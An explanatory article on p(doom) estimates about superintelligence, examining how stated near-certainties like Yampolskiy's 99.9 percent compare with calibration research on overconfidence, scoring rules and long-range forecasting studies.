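# Can anyone be 99.9 percent confident about what superintelligence will do? Calibration evidence and long-run forecasts

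## What does 99.9 percent confidence mean, and who claims it about superintelligence?

Superintelligence is AI that is better than the best humans at essentially every intellectual task. No one has built it, though several companies are trying. Some people who study it expect it to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Others think the danger is too small to worry about. Researchers and commentators often state the chance of such a catastrophe as a single number called p(doom), short for "probability of doom".

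The highest well-known estimate comes from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who has worked on AI safety for about fifteen years. People usually quote it as a 99.9 percent chance that superintelligent AI will destroy humanity within a hundred years.

After the podcaster Lex Fridman interviewed Roman Yampolskiy in 2024, Business Insider reported that Yampolskiy put the chance of superintelligent AI destroying all human civilization within a hundred years at 99.9 percent. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, however, Fridman supplies both the number and the timeframe. He introduces Yampolskiy as someone at "99.99 and many more nines percent", then asks him for the probability. When Yampolskiy asks over what timeframe, Fridman picks a hundred years. Yampolskiy replies with an analogy. He says controlling a superintelligence would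 take a "perpetual safety machine", which is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine because the software would have to be free of bugs on the first try and stay that way for a century or more.

He had earlier given a higher figure in his own words. On 12 March 2024 he posted on X that he was at 99.999999 percent, which leaves one chance in a hundred million of being wrong. He did not specify an event or a time limit. He linked to the *List of p(doom) values* kept by PauseAI, a campaign group, but the list doesn't make clear what he meant, since PauseAI warns that the people on it define p(doom) differently and often leave out the time horizon.

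Yampolskiy has stood by the claim since, but he attaches little meaning to the digits. When the podcaster Joe Rogan asked him about the 99.9 percent figure in July 2025, he called it another way of saying that we can't control superintelligence indefinitely, according to Gizmodo's *Joe Rogan’s Latest Episode Will Make You Question Everything About AI*. In September 2026 Nate Hagens, host of the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), asked whether the odds had changed. Yampolskiy answered that the number "just represents the impossibility of building a controlled superintelligence". He added that anyone asked for the odds of building a perpetual motion device would say zero, and that nobody would try to match each nine to a property of a model.

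So in 2026 he still held, roughly, that if anyone builds general superintelligence, people will not be able to control it, and after that it is a question of time. He is claiming that control is impossible, and the nines are a way of saying "certain". As probabilities, though, the versions differ greatly, since 99.9 percent leaves 100,000 times as much room for error as 99.999999 percent.

### The range of stated figures

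Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, has given a slightly lower figure. A New York Times profile, *A.I.’s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (12 September 2025), opens with the reporter recalling Yudkowsky telling him, when they first met, that there was a 99.5 percent chance AI was going to kill him. The remark is older than the article, and the anecdote includes no deadline. In a 2025 series of posts, *Against Muddling Through*, Joe Rogero, who writes on AI risk and largely shares Yudkowsky's outlook, put the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at about 98 percent if anyone builds it using anything remotely like current methods.

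Most people who publish a number choose a much lower one. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, cites a 2022 survey of 738 attendees of two academic AI conferences, in which 48 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. On 8 September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He gave only a lower bound, so his statement is consistent with an estimate of 11 percent or 90 percent.

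Hubinger's post got a lot of press, and inaccuracies appeared immediately. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted it correctly but then restated it as a chance of destruction by 2030, although a decade from September 2026 ends in 2036. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) listed it alongside a 10 to 20 percent estimate of extinction from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern neural networks. It also included a estimate from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes short of extinction.

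Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, is at the other end. In April 2024 he put the chance of AI wiping us out below 0.01 percent, less likely than an asteroid doing so. That implies more than 99.99 percent confidence in safety, so numerically he was much more confident than Yudkowsky. His tone hasn't softened. Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) reports that he calls extinction fears wrong and "extremely destructive". But his newer comparison is less precise. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reports LeCun's view that any guess is a wild one and that p(doom) is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Someone who puts nuclear holocaust at 1 percent could say the same while putting AI catastrophe at 0.1 percent, ten times LeCun's 2024 ceiling.

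Two others have expressed even more confidence. In December 2023, the software engineer Grady Booch compared the probability to that of all the oxygen in his room moving to one corner and suffocating him. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen put it at 0 percent in June 2024.

| Person | Figure | Date | Event | Time limit | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9% to 99.999999% | 2024 to 2026 | Loss of control, then destruction of humanity | 100 years in one interview, at the host's choice; otherwise none | Someone builds superintelligence (explicit in 2026) |
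| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 99.5% | Reported September 2025 | AI kills the reporter | None reported | None reported |
| Joe Rogero | About 98% | 2025 | Superintelligence kills everyone | None | Someone builds it with roughly current methods |
| Paul Christiano | 20% | 2023 | Most humans die | 10 years after powerful AI | Someone builds powerful AI |
| Paul Christiano | 46% | 2023 | Humanity irreversibly messes up its future | 10 years after powerful AI | Someone builds powerful AI |
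| Evan Hubinger | More than 10% | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years | None |
| Yann LeCun | Below 0.01% | April 2024 | AI wipes out humanity | None | None |

Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, has two rows because he estimated the probability of two events. Both estimates cover the ten years after someone builds powerful AI, which he defined as AI that makes human labor obsolete. His probability for the broader event, an irreversibly damaged future, is more than double his probability for mass death, so the estimate depends heavily on how the event is worded.

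### Conditional and unconditional forecasts

A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome assuming that something else happens first. Most of the very high figures are conditional, at least when the people who give them explain them fully, and readers often misread them. One reader asked Rogero whether it was appropriate to be 98 percent sure that superintelligence would arrive in the coming years. Rogero answered that he was less than 98 percent sure it would arrive within five years, and that the 98 percent applied only if someone built it.

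The two kinds of forecast are linked by an identity. For any deadline T:

P(catastrophe by T) = P(built by T) × P(catastrophe by T, given built by T) + P(not built by T) × P(catastrophe by T, given not built by T)

The last term covers disasters from weaker AI, such as a pathogen someone designs with its help. This example sets it to zero for simplicity. Someone who accepts Rogero's 98 percent, expects catastrophe soon after superintelligence is built, and sees a 10 percent chance of superintelligence within ten years should then give 9.8 percent for catastrophe within ten years, slightly below Hubinger's figure. If the chance of superintelligence in the decade is 50 percent, the result is 49 percent. Rogero's 98 and Hubinger's "more than 10" could therefore reflect the same view of how dangerous superintelligence is, which readers can't see from a list that ranks both figures in a single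 column.

The probability that superintelligence destroys humanity within a century is the probability that someone builds it in that time multiplied by the probability that it then destroys humanity, so it cannot be larger than either. A person who is 99.9 percent sure of this outcome must therefore be at least 99.9 percent sure that superintelligence will be built and at least 99.9 percent sure that it would then destroy humanity. Near-certainty that this won't happen requires only one of the two probabilities to be small. LeCun's ceiling of 0.01 percent is consistent with a 1 percent chance that superintelligence arrives in the period and a 1 percent chance that it would then be catastrophic. For a person who gives its arrival an even chance, the same ceiling requires a conditional risk below 0.02 percent, which is a much bolder claim about how safe superintelligence would be. The unconditional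 figure alone doesn't show which of these a person believes.

Yampolskiy's forecast makes much more sense if it is conditional on superintelligence being built. He told Hagens that he wants a permanent ban on general superintelligence, that not building something is easy, and that he saw some positive signs. He also told Fridman that he could be wrong. Asked what might explain his being wrong after a hundred years, he suggested that catastrophic events might have prevented the development of advanced microchips, or that somebody might have found another way to build AI that avoids the problems he describes. The first scenario would make an unconditional forecast false but would not affect a conditional one, because superintelligence would never exist. The second would count against both.

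PauseAI's list contains another example of this. A note beside the entry for its founder, Joep Meindertsma, explains that "the remaining 60%" consists largely of "we can pause", which puts the chance of doom at 40 percent. If 50 of those 60 points represent worlds that pause, the chance of doom without a pause would be 40 out of 50, or 80 percent. The 80 percent would better reflect how dangerous Meindertsma thinks the technology is, because the 40 percent is his estimate of the overall risk, which the chance of a pause lowers.

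This is also the main complaint in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, which calls a single p(doom) defeatist and asks for several probabilities, each assuming a different response by society. A person may give a high number because they think the world can't prevent catastrophe, or because they think it can but won't. According to the page, the forecast could help cause the catastrophe if the public mistakes the second belief for the first. The worry seems fair, and it applies to low numbers too. Someone may give a low number because they think the technology is harmless, or because they expect other people to take the danger seriously enough to deal with it.

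Different deadlines distort comparisons in much the same way. The hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened yet. If that rate is constant, a 99.9 percent chance over a hundred years works out at about 6.7 percent a year, or almost exactly 50 percent over ten years. Hubinger's floor of 10 percent over one decade, repeated every decade, would come to 65 percent over the century. The real rate would probably not be constant, and most of these forecasters expect it to rise with the technology. Still, 99.9 percent over a century and 10 percent over a decade can look like opposite views when the yearly risks behind them differ by a factor of about six.

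### Degrees of belief and odds

Many people object to putting any number on this. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) suggests that people who find the question too tangled just make up a number. Scribner says there is no scientific way to determine the odds, and quotes Hinton as saying that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", though Hinton himself gives 10 to 20 percent.

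These objections are right about one sense of probability. When an insurer says that a house has a 0.3 percent chance of burning down this year, the number summarizes what happened to many similar houses. There is no such record for superintelligence. In the other sense, a probability is a degree of belief. A person is 99.9 percent sure of a claim if she values a prize for the claim being true exactly as much as the same prize for drawing a white ball from an urn with 999 white balls and one black one. The number describes her state of mind, and it can be a gut feeling and still have a definite meaning. Hinton, for example, has said that his own estimate of the risk is above 50 percent, but he gives a range of 10 to 20 percent after taking account of what other people think.

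Extreme probabilities are easier to grasp as odds, which are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. At 99.9 percent confidence, the odds are 0.999 / 0.001, or 999 to 1.

| Stated confidence | Odds | Expected errors in 10,000 such claims, if the confidence is warranted |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 9,999 to 1 | 1 |

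The last two rows differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but each additional nine multiplies the odds by about ten. Yudkowsky's side evidently cares about the difference. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* corrects Hinton for attributing 99.999 percent to Yudkowsky and says five nines "would constitute an insane degree of confidence". The reported 99.5 percent is odds of 199 to 1, while five nines is 99,999 to 1, about five hundred times as high.

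### Calibration, resolution and scores

A single outcome is weak evidence of whether such a degree of belief was right, because unlikely things do happen. The usual test is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. If a person is well calibrated, about 90 percent of the claims to which they gave 90 percent should have come true. If only 70 percent did, the person is overconfident, which means their stated probabilities are more extreme than their rate of being right warrants. The claims can be about different things, so the test can be applied to someone who forecasts an unprecedented event, provided that they have also made many forecasts whose outcomes are now known.

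Testing calibration near 100 percent confidence takes a lot of data. Someone who makes 100 independent claims at 99.9 percent confidence, and is right that often, has a 90 percent chance of getting them all right. If they are right only 99 percent of the time, they make ten times as many errors on average but still have a 37 percent chance of a perfect record, so a perfect record on 100 claims is weak evidence that 99.9 percent confidence is justified.

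A forecaster can also be perfectly calibrated but useless. In a town where it rains on 30 percent of days, a forecaster who says "30 percent" every morning is perfectly calibrated but lacks resolution, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Suppose a second forecaster says 90 percent on a quarter of the days and 10 percent on the rest, and it rains on 90 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second. This forecaster is also calibrated and also gives 30 percent on average, but has better resolution.

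The Brier score differs between the two forecasters. It is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The forecaster who always says 30 percent averages 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. The better forecaster averages 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. The whole difference of 0.12 comes from resolution. Poor calibration would raise the score.

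The Brier score penalizes a forecast by at most 1 point. Someone who says 99.9 percent and is wrong scores 0.998, and someone who says 99.999999 percent and is wrong scores just under 1, so the five extra nines add almost nothing to the penalty. The log score, where lower is also better, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. On this score, the same two errors get 6.9 and 18.4. If the catastrophe came, LeCun's 0.01 percent would score at least 9.2, and Andreessen's zero would score infinity. A wrong forecast made with 99.99 percent confidence gets the same penalty whether it predicted catastrophe or safety.

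Consider someone deciding whether to say 90 percent or 99.9 percent. If the claim is true, the log score falls from 0.105 to 0.001, a gain of about 0.10. If the claim is false, the score rises from 2.3 to 6.9, a loss of about 4.6. The bolder statement therefore risks 4.6 to win 0.10. Let q be the forecaster's actual degree of belief. The move pays on average only if

q × 0.104 > (1 − q) × 4.605

which gives q > 0.978. Anyone less than 97.8 percent sure should prefer to say 90.

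Under either score, forecasters get the best expected score by stating exactly what they believe. For a person who is 95 percent sure, saying 95 gives an expected log score of 0.20, saying 90 gives 0.22, and saying 99.9 gives 0.35. Rounding down to 90 makes the expected score only slightly worse, while rounding up to 99.9 makes it about three-quarters worse. Going from 99.9 to 99.99 percent improves the expected log score only for someone who is more than 99.96 percent sure.

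## How often are people wrong when they say 99.9 percent?

In the best-known test of 99.9 percent confidence, people were wrong 120 to 190 times in a thousand, instead of once.

The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested this in *Knowing with Certainty* (1977). In Experiment 2, they gave 66 people pairs of causes of death, such as asthma and tornadoes. For each pair, participants chose the cause that kills more people in the United States and stated the odds that they were right. Because they had to give odds, people who would have written "100 percent" whenever they felt sure had to decide whether they meant 100 to 1, 1,000 to 1 or a million to 1.

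In Experiment 3, the psychologists gave 40 other people the same task after a lecture on calibration. In Experiment 4, they gave 42 people general-knowledge questions instead. The table shows how often people were right when they gave odds of 1,000 to 1, and the odds that would have matched their accuracy.

| Experiment | Participants | Questions | Correct at 1,000 to 1 | Odds matching that accuracy |
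|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66 | Causes of death | 81% | About 4 to 1 |
| 3 | 40 | Causes of death, after the lecture | 84% | About 5 to 1 |
| 4 | 42 | General knowledge | 88% | About 7 to 1 |

The participants were right more often when they gave higher odds, but their odds rose much faster than their accuracy. At odds of a million to 1, they still got 4 to 10 percent of their answers wrong, depending on the experiment.

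Not knowing what 1,000 to 1 means explains little of the error. The lecture tested this by teaching participants about probability, odds and calibration before they answered any questions. They then chose very high odds less often, but when they chose 1,000 to 1 they were still wrong 16 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent without the lecture.

People may also exaggerate when they have nothing to lose. To test this, the psychologists offered participants a bet on the answers to which they had given odds of 50 to 1 or more. A participant would pay $1 for each of these answers that was wrong. For every answer in the bet, right or wrong, the experimenters would draw a chip from a bag in which 1 chip in 51 was a winner, and pay the participant $1 if they drew a winner. Anyone whose odds were justified would at least break even on average. Most people who got the offer accepted it, and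 it was a bad deal for them. At 85 percent accuracy, 100 such answers would cost $15 and win back about $2. The bet only tested confidence of 50 to 1 and above, so it doesn't prove that anyone took 1,000 to 1 literally, but the people who accepted clearly believed they were far more reliable than they were.

People who are wrong this often when they say 99.9 percent would score better by saying 50 percent every time, which takes no knowledge. Someone who says 99.9 percent and is right 84 percent of the time gets an average log score of 1.11, where lower is better. Always saying 50 percent gets 0.69, and saying 84 percent gets 0.44.

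### Other groups and other kinds of question

People are also overconfident when they estimate quantities. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) reviewed experiments in which people gave ranges that they were 98 percent sure contained the true value. The true value fell outside 20 to 50 percent of the ranges, instead of the 2 percent expected if people were well calibrated.

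Professional experience doesn't reliably prevent overconfidence. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Each judged how likely 30 to 40 statements were to be true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined. When the officials said 90 percent, they were right about 57 percent of the time. When they answered 0 or 100 percent, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Some answered in words instead, and 32 percent of the statements they called "almost certain" were false.

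The officials' average Brier score was 0.280. Answering 50 percent to every statement would have scored 0.250, and 68 percent of the officials did worse than that. They were good at judging which statements were more likely than others, but their overconfidence outweighed that advantage. The survey's main limitation is that it measured quick reactions, and officials presumably think harder about real decisions. Most of the statements were also about the present. The officials were even more overconfident on those about the future, although those may have been harder.

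### Is the overconfidence real?

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, argued that people are good judges of their own knowledge and that experimenters make them look bad by choosing unusual questions. Suppose a German has to say which of two German cities is larger. If she doesn't remember the populations, she might look for a clue, such as whether only one of them has a soccer team in the top league. Among West German cities of more than 100,000 people, the city with the team was larger in 91 percent of such pairs. Someone who follows this clue and says she is 91 percent sure is therefore perfectly calibrated across all those pairs. But an experimenter who likes surprising questions will pick many pairs where the smaller city has the team, and the same person will look badly overconfident on those.

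This objection applies to questions about causes of death. Tornadoes make the news and asthma rarely does, so news coverage is a misleading clue to which kills more people, and misleading pairs make interesting questions. In their 1976 review, Lichtenstein and her coauthors warn that perfect calibration is impossible on "deceptive" questions, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia, and recommend using a large number of questions to guard against the problem.

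Fair sampling of questions removes nearly all of the average overconfidence. Gigerenzer and colleagues found that participants were overconfident by about 14 percentage points on an ordinary set of general-knowledge questions, but by about zero on pairs from a random sample of German cities. That average covers all levels of confidence, and under their theory some overconfidence remains at the very top. The theory is that people say 100 percent when they think they remember the answer and need no clue, and that they are sometimes wrong because memory fails, which better sampling would not fix.

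Random sampling may also be the wrong standard for a forecast about superintelligence. Most of what people are 99.9 percent sure of is mundane, such as which country Paris is in, and they may well be right about 99.9 percent of it. But their accuracy on such easy questions is weak evidence of their accuracy on disputed ones. Informed people disagree about superintelligence because they interpret the clues differently, which makes it more like the hard questions that experimenters select than like a random draw from everything a person believes.

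In Friedman's survey, officials tended to lean toward whichever statement they were asked about. For a subset of questions, half the officials judged a statement and the other half judged its opposite, for example that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, or that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average probabilities should add up to about 100 percent, but they added up to 110 percent on average, and to more than 100 percent for 244 of the 280 questions. If this carries over to superintelligence, people asked for the chance of catastrophe will give somewhat more pessimistic answers than people asked for the chance of survival.

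A separate objection, which Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu set out in 1994, is that random error can make people look overconfident. Suppose someone's beliefs are perfectly calibrated, but the numbers she states for them are sometimes too high and sometimes too low. When she says 99.9 percent, her real belief can be only slightly higher, but it can be much lower. On average, then, her real belief is below 99.9 percent when she states that number, so she looks overconfident even though she has no bias toward confidence.

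How much of this overconfidence random error explains depends on how often people slip. Suppose that some statements of 99.9 percent are slips by people who are really 75 percent confident, and that the rest are warranted. The error rate would reach 1 percent, ten times what it should be, if only about 4 percent of the statements were slips. It would reach the 16 percent of Experiment 3 if about 64 percent were. Random error could therefore easily make 99.9 percent confidence ten times less reliable than it sounds, but it explains the whole 1977 result only if most people who said 1,000 to 1 were really much less confident.

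If claims made at 1,000 to 1 turn out false 16 percent of the time, a listener who knows nothing else about the speaker or the question should expect about that many errors, whether the speakers are biased or just careless. This applies equally to Yampolskiy's 99.9 percent confidence in catastrophe and LeCun's implied 99.99 percent confidence in safety. The average of 84 percent correct could come from a mixture of people, some nearly always right and others right 70 percent of the time, and the listener can't tell from a speaker's stated confidence which group he is in. She can reasonably trust him more if he has a good record or a good argument.

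### Who is well calibrated?

Weather forecasters were the main exception in Lichtenstein and colleagues' review. They had attached probabilities to their forecasts every day for several years and were quite well calibrated. Gideon Keren found another exception in *Facing Uncertainty in the Game of Bridge* (1987). He asked bridge players how likely a side was to make its contract, which is the number of tricks it has promised to win. Experts were close to perfectly calibrated, while amateurs were overconfident.

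*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analyzed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 volunteers made over three years in the Good Judgment Project, an entry in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The 344 questions, such as who would win Taiwan's presidential election, stayed open for an average of 114 days. On average, the forecasters were 65.4 percent sure of the outcome they considered most likely, and they were right 63.3 percent of the time. They were therefore overconfident by about 2 points, compared with an average of 9 points in laboratory studies, according to one review the paper cites.

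People who forecast high-stakes events aren't always overconfident. Friedman cites a study by David Mandel and Alan Barnes that examined 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit and found that the analysts were underconfident.

The weather forecasters, bridge players and tournament volunteers all answered many similar questions and found out within hours, days or months whether they were right. The weather forecasters and volunteers also had to give numerical probabilities, and the volunteers saw their scores on a public ranking. Fast, repeated feedback therefore seems to produce good calibration. Lichtenstein and her coauthors suggested in 1976 that experience explained the weather forecasters' success, but they wanted more research on how much training and what kind of feedback good calibration requires.

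Feedback alone doesn't seem to be enough to correct overconfidence. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged how likely it was that white blood cells in images were cancerous, and they learned the right answer after each of the first 100 images. They could tell the two kinds of cell apart about 70 percent of the time, but nearly half of their answers were either 10 percent or lower or 90 percent or higher. They next saw an AI program's answers to the same images, then took a test without it. Calibration improved only among the participants who had seen the program's original probabilities. The program was 94 percent accurate, but these probabilities were more cautious than that accuracy warranted because its developers had trained it on human judgments. Other participants saw either answers with no probabilities or more extreme probabilities, which the experimenters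 had adjusted to match the program's accuracy. These participants stayed about as overconfident as before.

The experimenters also fitted a curve relating stated probabilities to the truth. At the start, the correct log odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) were only about 0.29 times the log odds that participants stated. A stated probability of 99.9 percent has log odds of 6.9, which the curve reduces to 2.0, or a probability of 88 percent. This extrapolation is rough because the curve summarizes answers at all levels of confidence, but it matches the best of the three results from 1977. After the cautious AI, the factor rose from 0.29 to about 0.55. Someone saying 99.9 percent would then be right about 98 percent of the time, and so wrong about twenty times as often as they claimed.

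Moore and colleagues compared tournament volunteers with one, two and three years of experience and found that the extra years did not improve calibration either. A one-hour course did, which organizers gave to a random selection of volunteers before they made any forecasts. It taught them to check how often similar events had happened, to average several opinions and to watch for overconfidence. The course cut overconfidence from 4.3 points to 2.0 among people who worked alone, and from 2.8 to 0.7 among people who worked in online teams of about fifteen.

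Even shorter training helps somewhat. A random group of Friedman's officials spent about two minutes before they started reading that earlier participants had been overconfident and that nearly all of them would have scored better by being less sure. This group's average Brier score was 0.274, better than the 0.291 of the officials who read nothing. Reduced certainty accounted for 91 percent of the improvement.

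So the two-minute lesson worked mainly by getting people to give less extreme answers. The cautious AI did much the same, since novices in that group improved no more at recognizing cancerous cells than those in the other groups. Giving less extreme answers helps someone who says 90 percent and is right 57 percent of the time. But it doesn't teach anyone to find the rare claims that deserve 99.9 percent, which would also take much better resolution.

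### Forecasts close to certainty

Even the tournament volunteers did badly at the top of the scale. They said they were absolutely certain in 7.8 percent of their about half a million forecasts, and they were right in 84 percent of those cases. That means roughly 6,000 of the nearly 39,000 forecasts made with certainty were wrong. Forecasts made with 95 percent confidence did better, coming true 90 percent of the time.

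This result is harder to dismiss than the laboratory ones. Most of the volunteers spent several hours a week reading and researching. They knew they would be scored, and they could change their forecasts at any time. But the questions were difficult. The sponsor tried to leave out events with a chance below 10 percent or above 90 percent, so volunteers who were certain were usually certain about something the sponsor considered open. We should therefore expect more errors than on ordinary certainties, but anyone who is certain about a question on which informed people disagree is in the same situation.

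Over the whole time a question was open, the volunteers' forecasts above 95 percent were generally no more accurate than their forecasts between 86 and 95 percent. Their most confident forecasts were least accurate soon after a question opened, when a lot could still happen. Moore and his coauthors compare volunteers who made these early forecasts to a batter "swinging for the fences", who accepts a greater risk of striking out for the chance of a home run. Some volunteers may therefore have stated certainty as a gamble on a good score, though the Brier score does not reward this on average.

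The best forecasters made better use of high probabilities. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues looked at 888,328 forecasts on yes-or-no questions from the same project, of which 19 percent were exactly 0 or 100 percent. They rounded the forecasts to see how much information the exact numbers contained. In one test, they divided the scale into seven equal parts and moved each forecast to the middle of its part, so anything above about 86 percent became 93 percent. This made the average Brier score only 1.9 percent worse for all forecasters together, but 40 percent worse for superforecasters, the top 2 percent of participants. With narrower categories at the two ends of the scale, the superforecasters' score was only about 6 percent worse.

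This suggests that when superforecasters went well above 93 percent, they usually had good reason to, but it doesn't show that they could tell 99 percent from 99.9. A correct forecast gets a Brier score of 0.0001 at 99 percent and 0.000001 at 99.9, a negligible difference when the average score is 0.093. The log score separates the two better, and Friedman and colleagues found that their results held under it too. But a wrong forecast of 0 or 100 percent gets an infinite log score, so they first had to alter every forecast at those two values, nearly a fifth of their data. The forecasts were also made an average of only 76 days before the questions closed, so they provide little evidence of skill over several years.

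Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, have a different problem with near-certain events. Suppose a contract pays $1 in a year and a trader could earn 5 percent interest on her money elsewhere. Unless the market pays interest too, the contract is worth only about 95 cents to her, even if she is certain it will pay. A price of 95 cents could therefore reflect a probability of 95 percent, 99.9 percent or anything between.

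### What it would take to demonstrate 99.9 percent

Calibration data can show that a group is much less reliable than 99.9 percent, and it usually takes few forecasts to do so. Showing that someone really is that reliable is much harder. Suppose a forecaster makes n independent forecasts at 99.9 percent confidence and gets all of them right. If her true error rate were 0.1 percent, the chance of such a perfect record would be 0.999 to the power of n. For the record to rule out an error rate of 0.1 percent or more with 95 percent assurance, that chance must be no higher than 5 percent:

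0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,994.2

She therefore needs 2,995 forecasts without an error. If she makes one error, she needs about 4,740 forecasts in total to give the same assurance. At one forecast a week, the perfect record would take nearly 58 years.

The test is also hard to pass. A forecaster who is wrong once in a thousand times, as she claims, has only a 5 percent chance of getting through 2,995 forecasts without an error. To have a good chance, she needs a much lower error rate than she claims. At 0.01 percent, she would pass about 74 percent of the time. An imperfect record is therefore weak evidence against her claim, though a dozen errors in the first hundred forecasts would be overwhelming evidence.

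Most large collections of forecasts contain far fewer independent tests than they appear to. The half a million forecasts that Moore and his coauthors analyzed covered only 344 questions. If a thousand people are certain that the same candidate will win and she loses, they are all wrong, possibly for the same reason. Even a participant who was certain about all 344 questions and right every time would have shown, with 95 percent confidence, only that her error rate was below about 0.9 percent, and the average volunteer forecast on just 65 questions.

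The same problem affects someone who draws many conclusions from one theory. If she makes 3,000 predictions from a theory about AI, and they all depend on the same assumption, they will tend to be right or wrong together, so they count for much less than 3,000 separate tests. The predictions also have to be about as hard as the disputed questions, because correctly predicting 3,000 sunrises would satisfy the formula without showing anything about her judgment on those questions.

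Each extra nine of confidence multiplies the number of error-free forecasts needed to support it by ten. The 99.99 percent implied by LeCun's 2024 ceiling needs about 30,000, and the 99.999999 percent that Yampolskiy posted needs about 300 million. Neither of them could make that many forecasts in a lifetime, so their confidence has to come from the strength of an argument and from how often arguments of that kind turn out to be sound.

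## How accurate have forecasts of ten years or more been?

In most calibration studies, researchers can check the answers immediately or within a few months. It may be decades before anyone can check a forecast about superintelligence, and researchers have scored very few forecasts that far ahead. Much of the evidence comes from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania who began running forecasting tournaments in the mid-1980s.

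Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) describes his first large project, in which 284 experts in fields such as political science and economics made 82,361 forecasts over about 20 years, such as whether a government would keep power after the next election. According to *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), an article in The Atlantic, 15 percent of the events the experts considered impossible or nearly impossible happened. About 27 percent of their "sure things" did not happen, according to a review of *Superforecasting*, a later book by Tetlock and Dan Gardner. In a Knowledge at Wharton interview, *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said that when experts were 90 percent confident, they were right about 70 percent of the time. He also said that confident pundits with one big idea forecast worse, on average, than more cautious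 people who draw on many ideas.

The experts answered in steps of 10 percentage points, so someone who thought an event had a 3 percent chance had to choose between zero and 10 percent. But rounding can't explain the errors, because a 15 percent error rate is too high even for people who meant 10 percent. Laboratory participants who gave odds of 1,000 to 1 were wrong about as often.

Most of the forecasts scored in the 2005 book looked one to five years ahead. In 2015 Tetlock wrote that there was no evidence that anyone could predict politics or economics ten years out "beyond the excruciatingly obvious", and that his experts' accuracy had declined toward chance by five years. Muehlhauser looked up the scores for *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and found a smaller decline than he had expected. The experts were already badly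 calibrated on forecasts of one or two years, with probabilities that missed the actual frequencies by about 15 percentage points. On longer forecasts they missed by about 16.

### The forecasts of 1988 and 1997

As a side exercise, Tetlock had asked some forecasters about the next 10 and 25 years, and the last of those forecasts came due in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2024).

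Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups judged how likely each of 21 possible nuclear powers was to declare that it had nuclear weapons, and to prove it with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes, such as a secession from Sudan or a change in the border between Russia and Ukraine. They spent roughly a minute on each country.

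The researchers chose things that change slowly to give forecasters a fair chance. They also left out countries, such as Iceland, that nobody suspected of wanting nuclear weapons. Over 25 years, 5 of the 42 proliferation questions (12 percent) and 9 of the 40 border questions (23 percent) ended in a change. The five cases of proliferation involved only India, Pakistan and North Korea, because the last two were on both lists.

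The researchers compared specialists, such as people who had written about nuclear proliferation, with well-educated generalists. They also scored two simple rules. One always predicts no change, and the other always states the base rate, which is the share of cases in which a change occurred. Nobody could have known that share in advance. The table gives the average Brier scores, where lower is better.

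| Topic | Years ahead | Base rate | Always "no change" | Always the base rate | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation | 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Proliferation | 10 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Proliferation | 25 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
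| Borders | 25 | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

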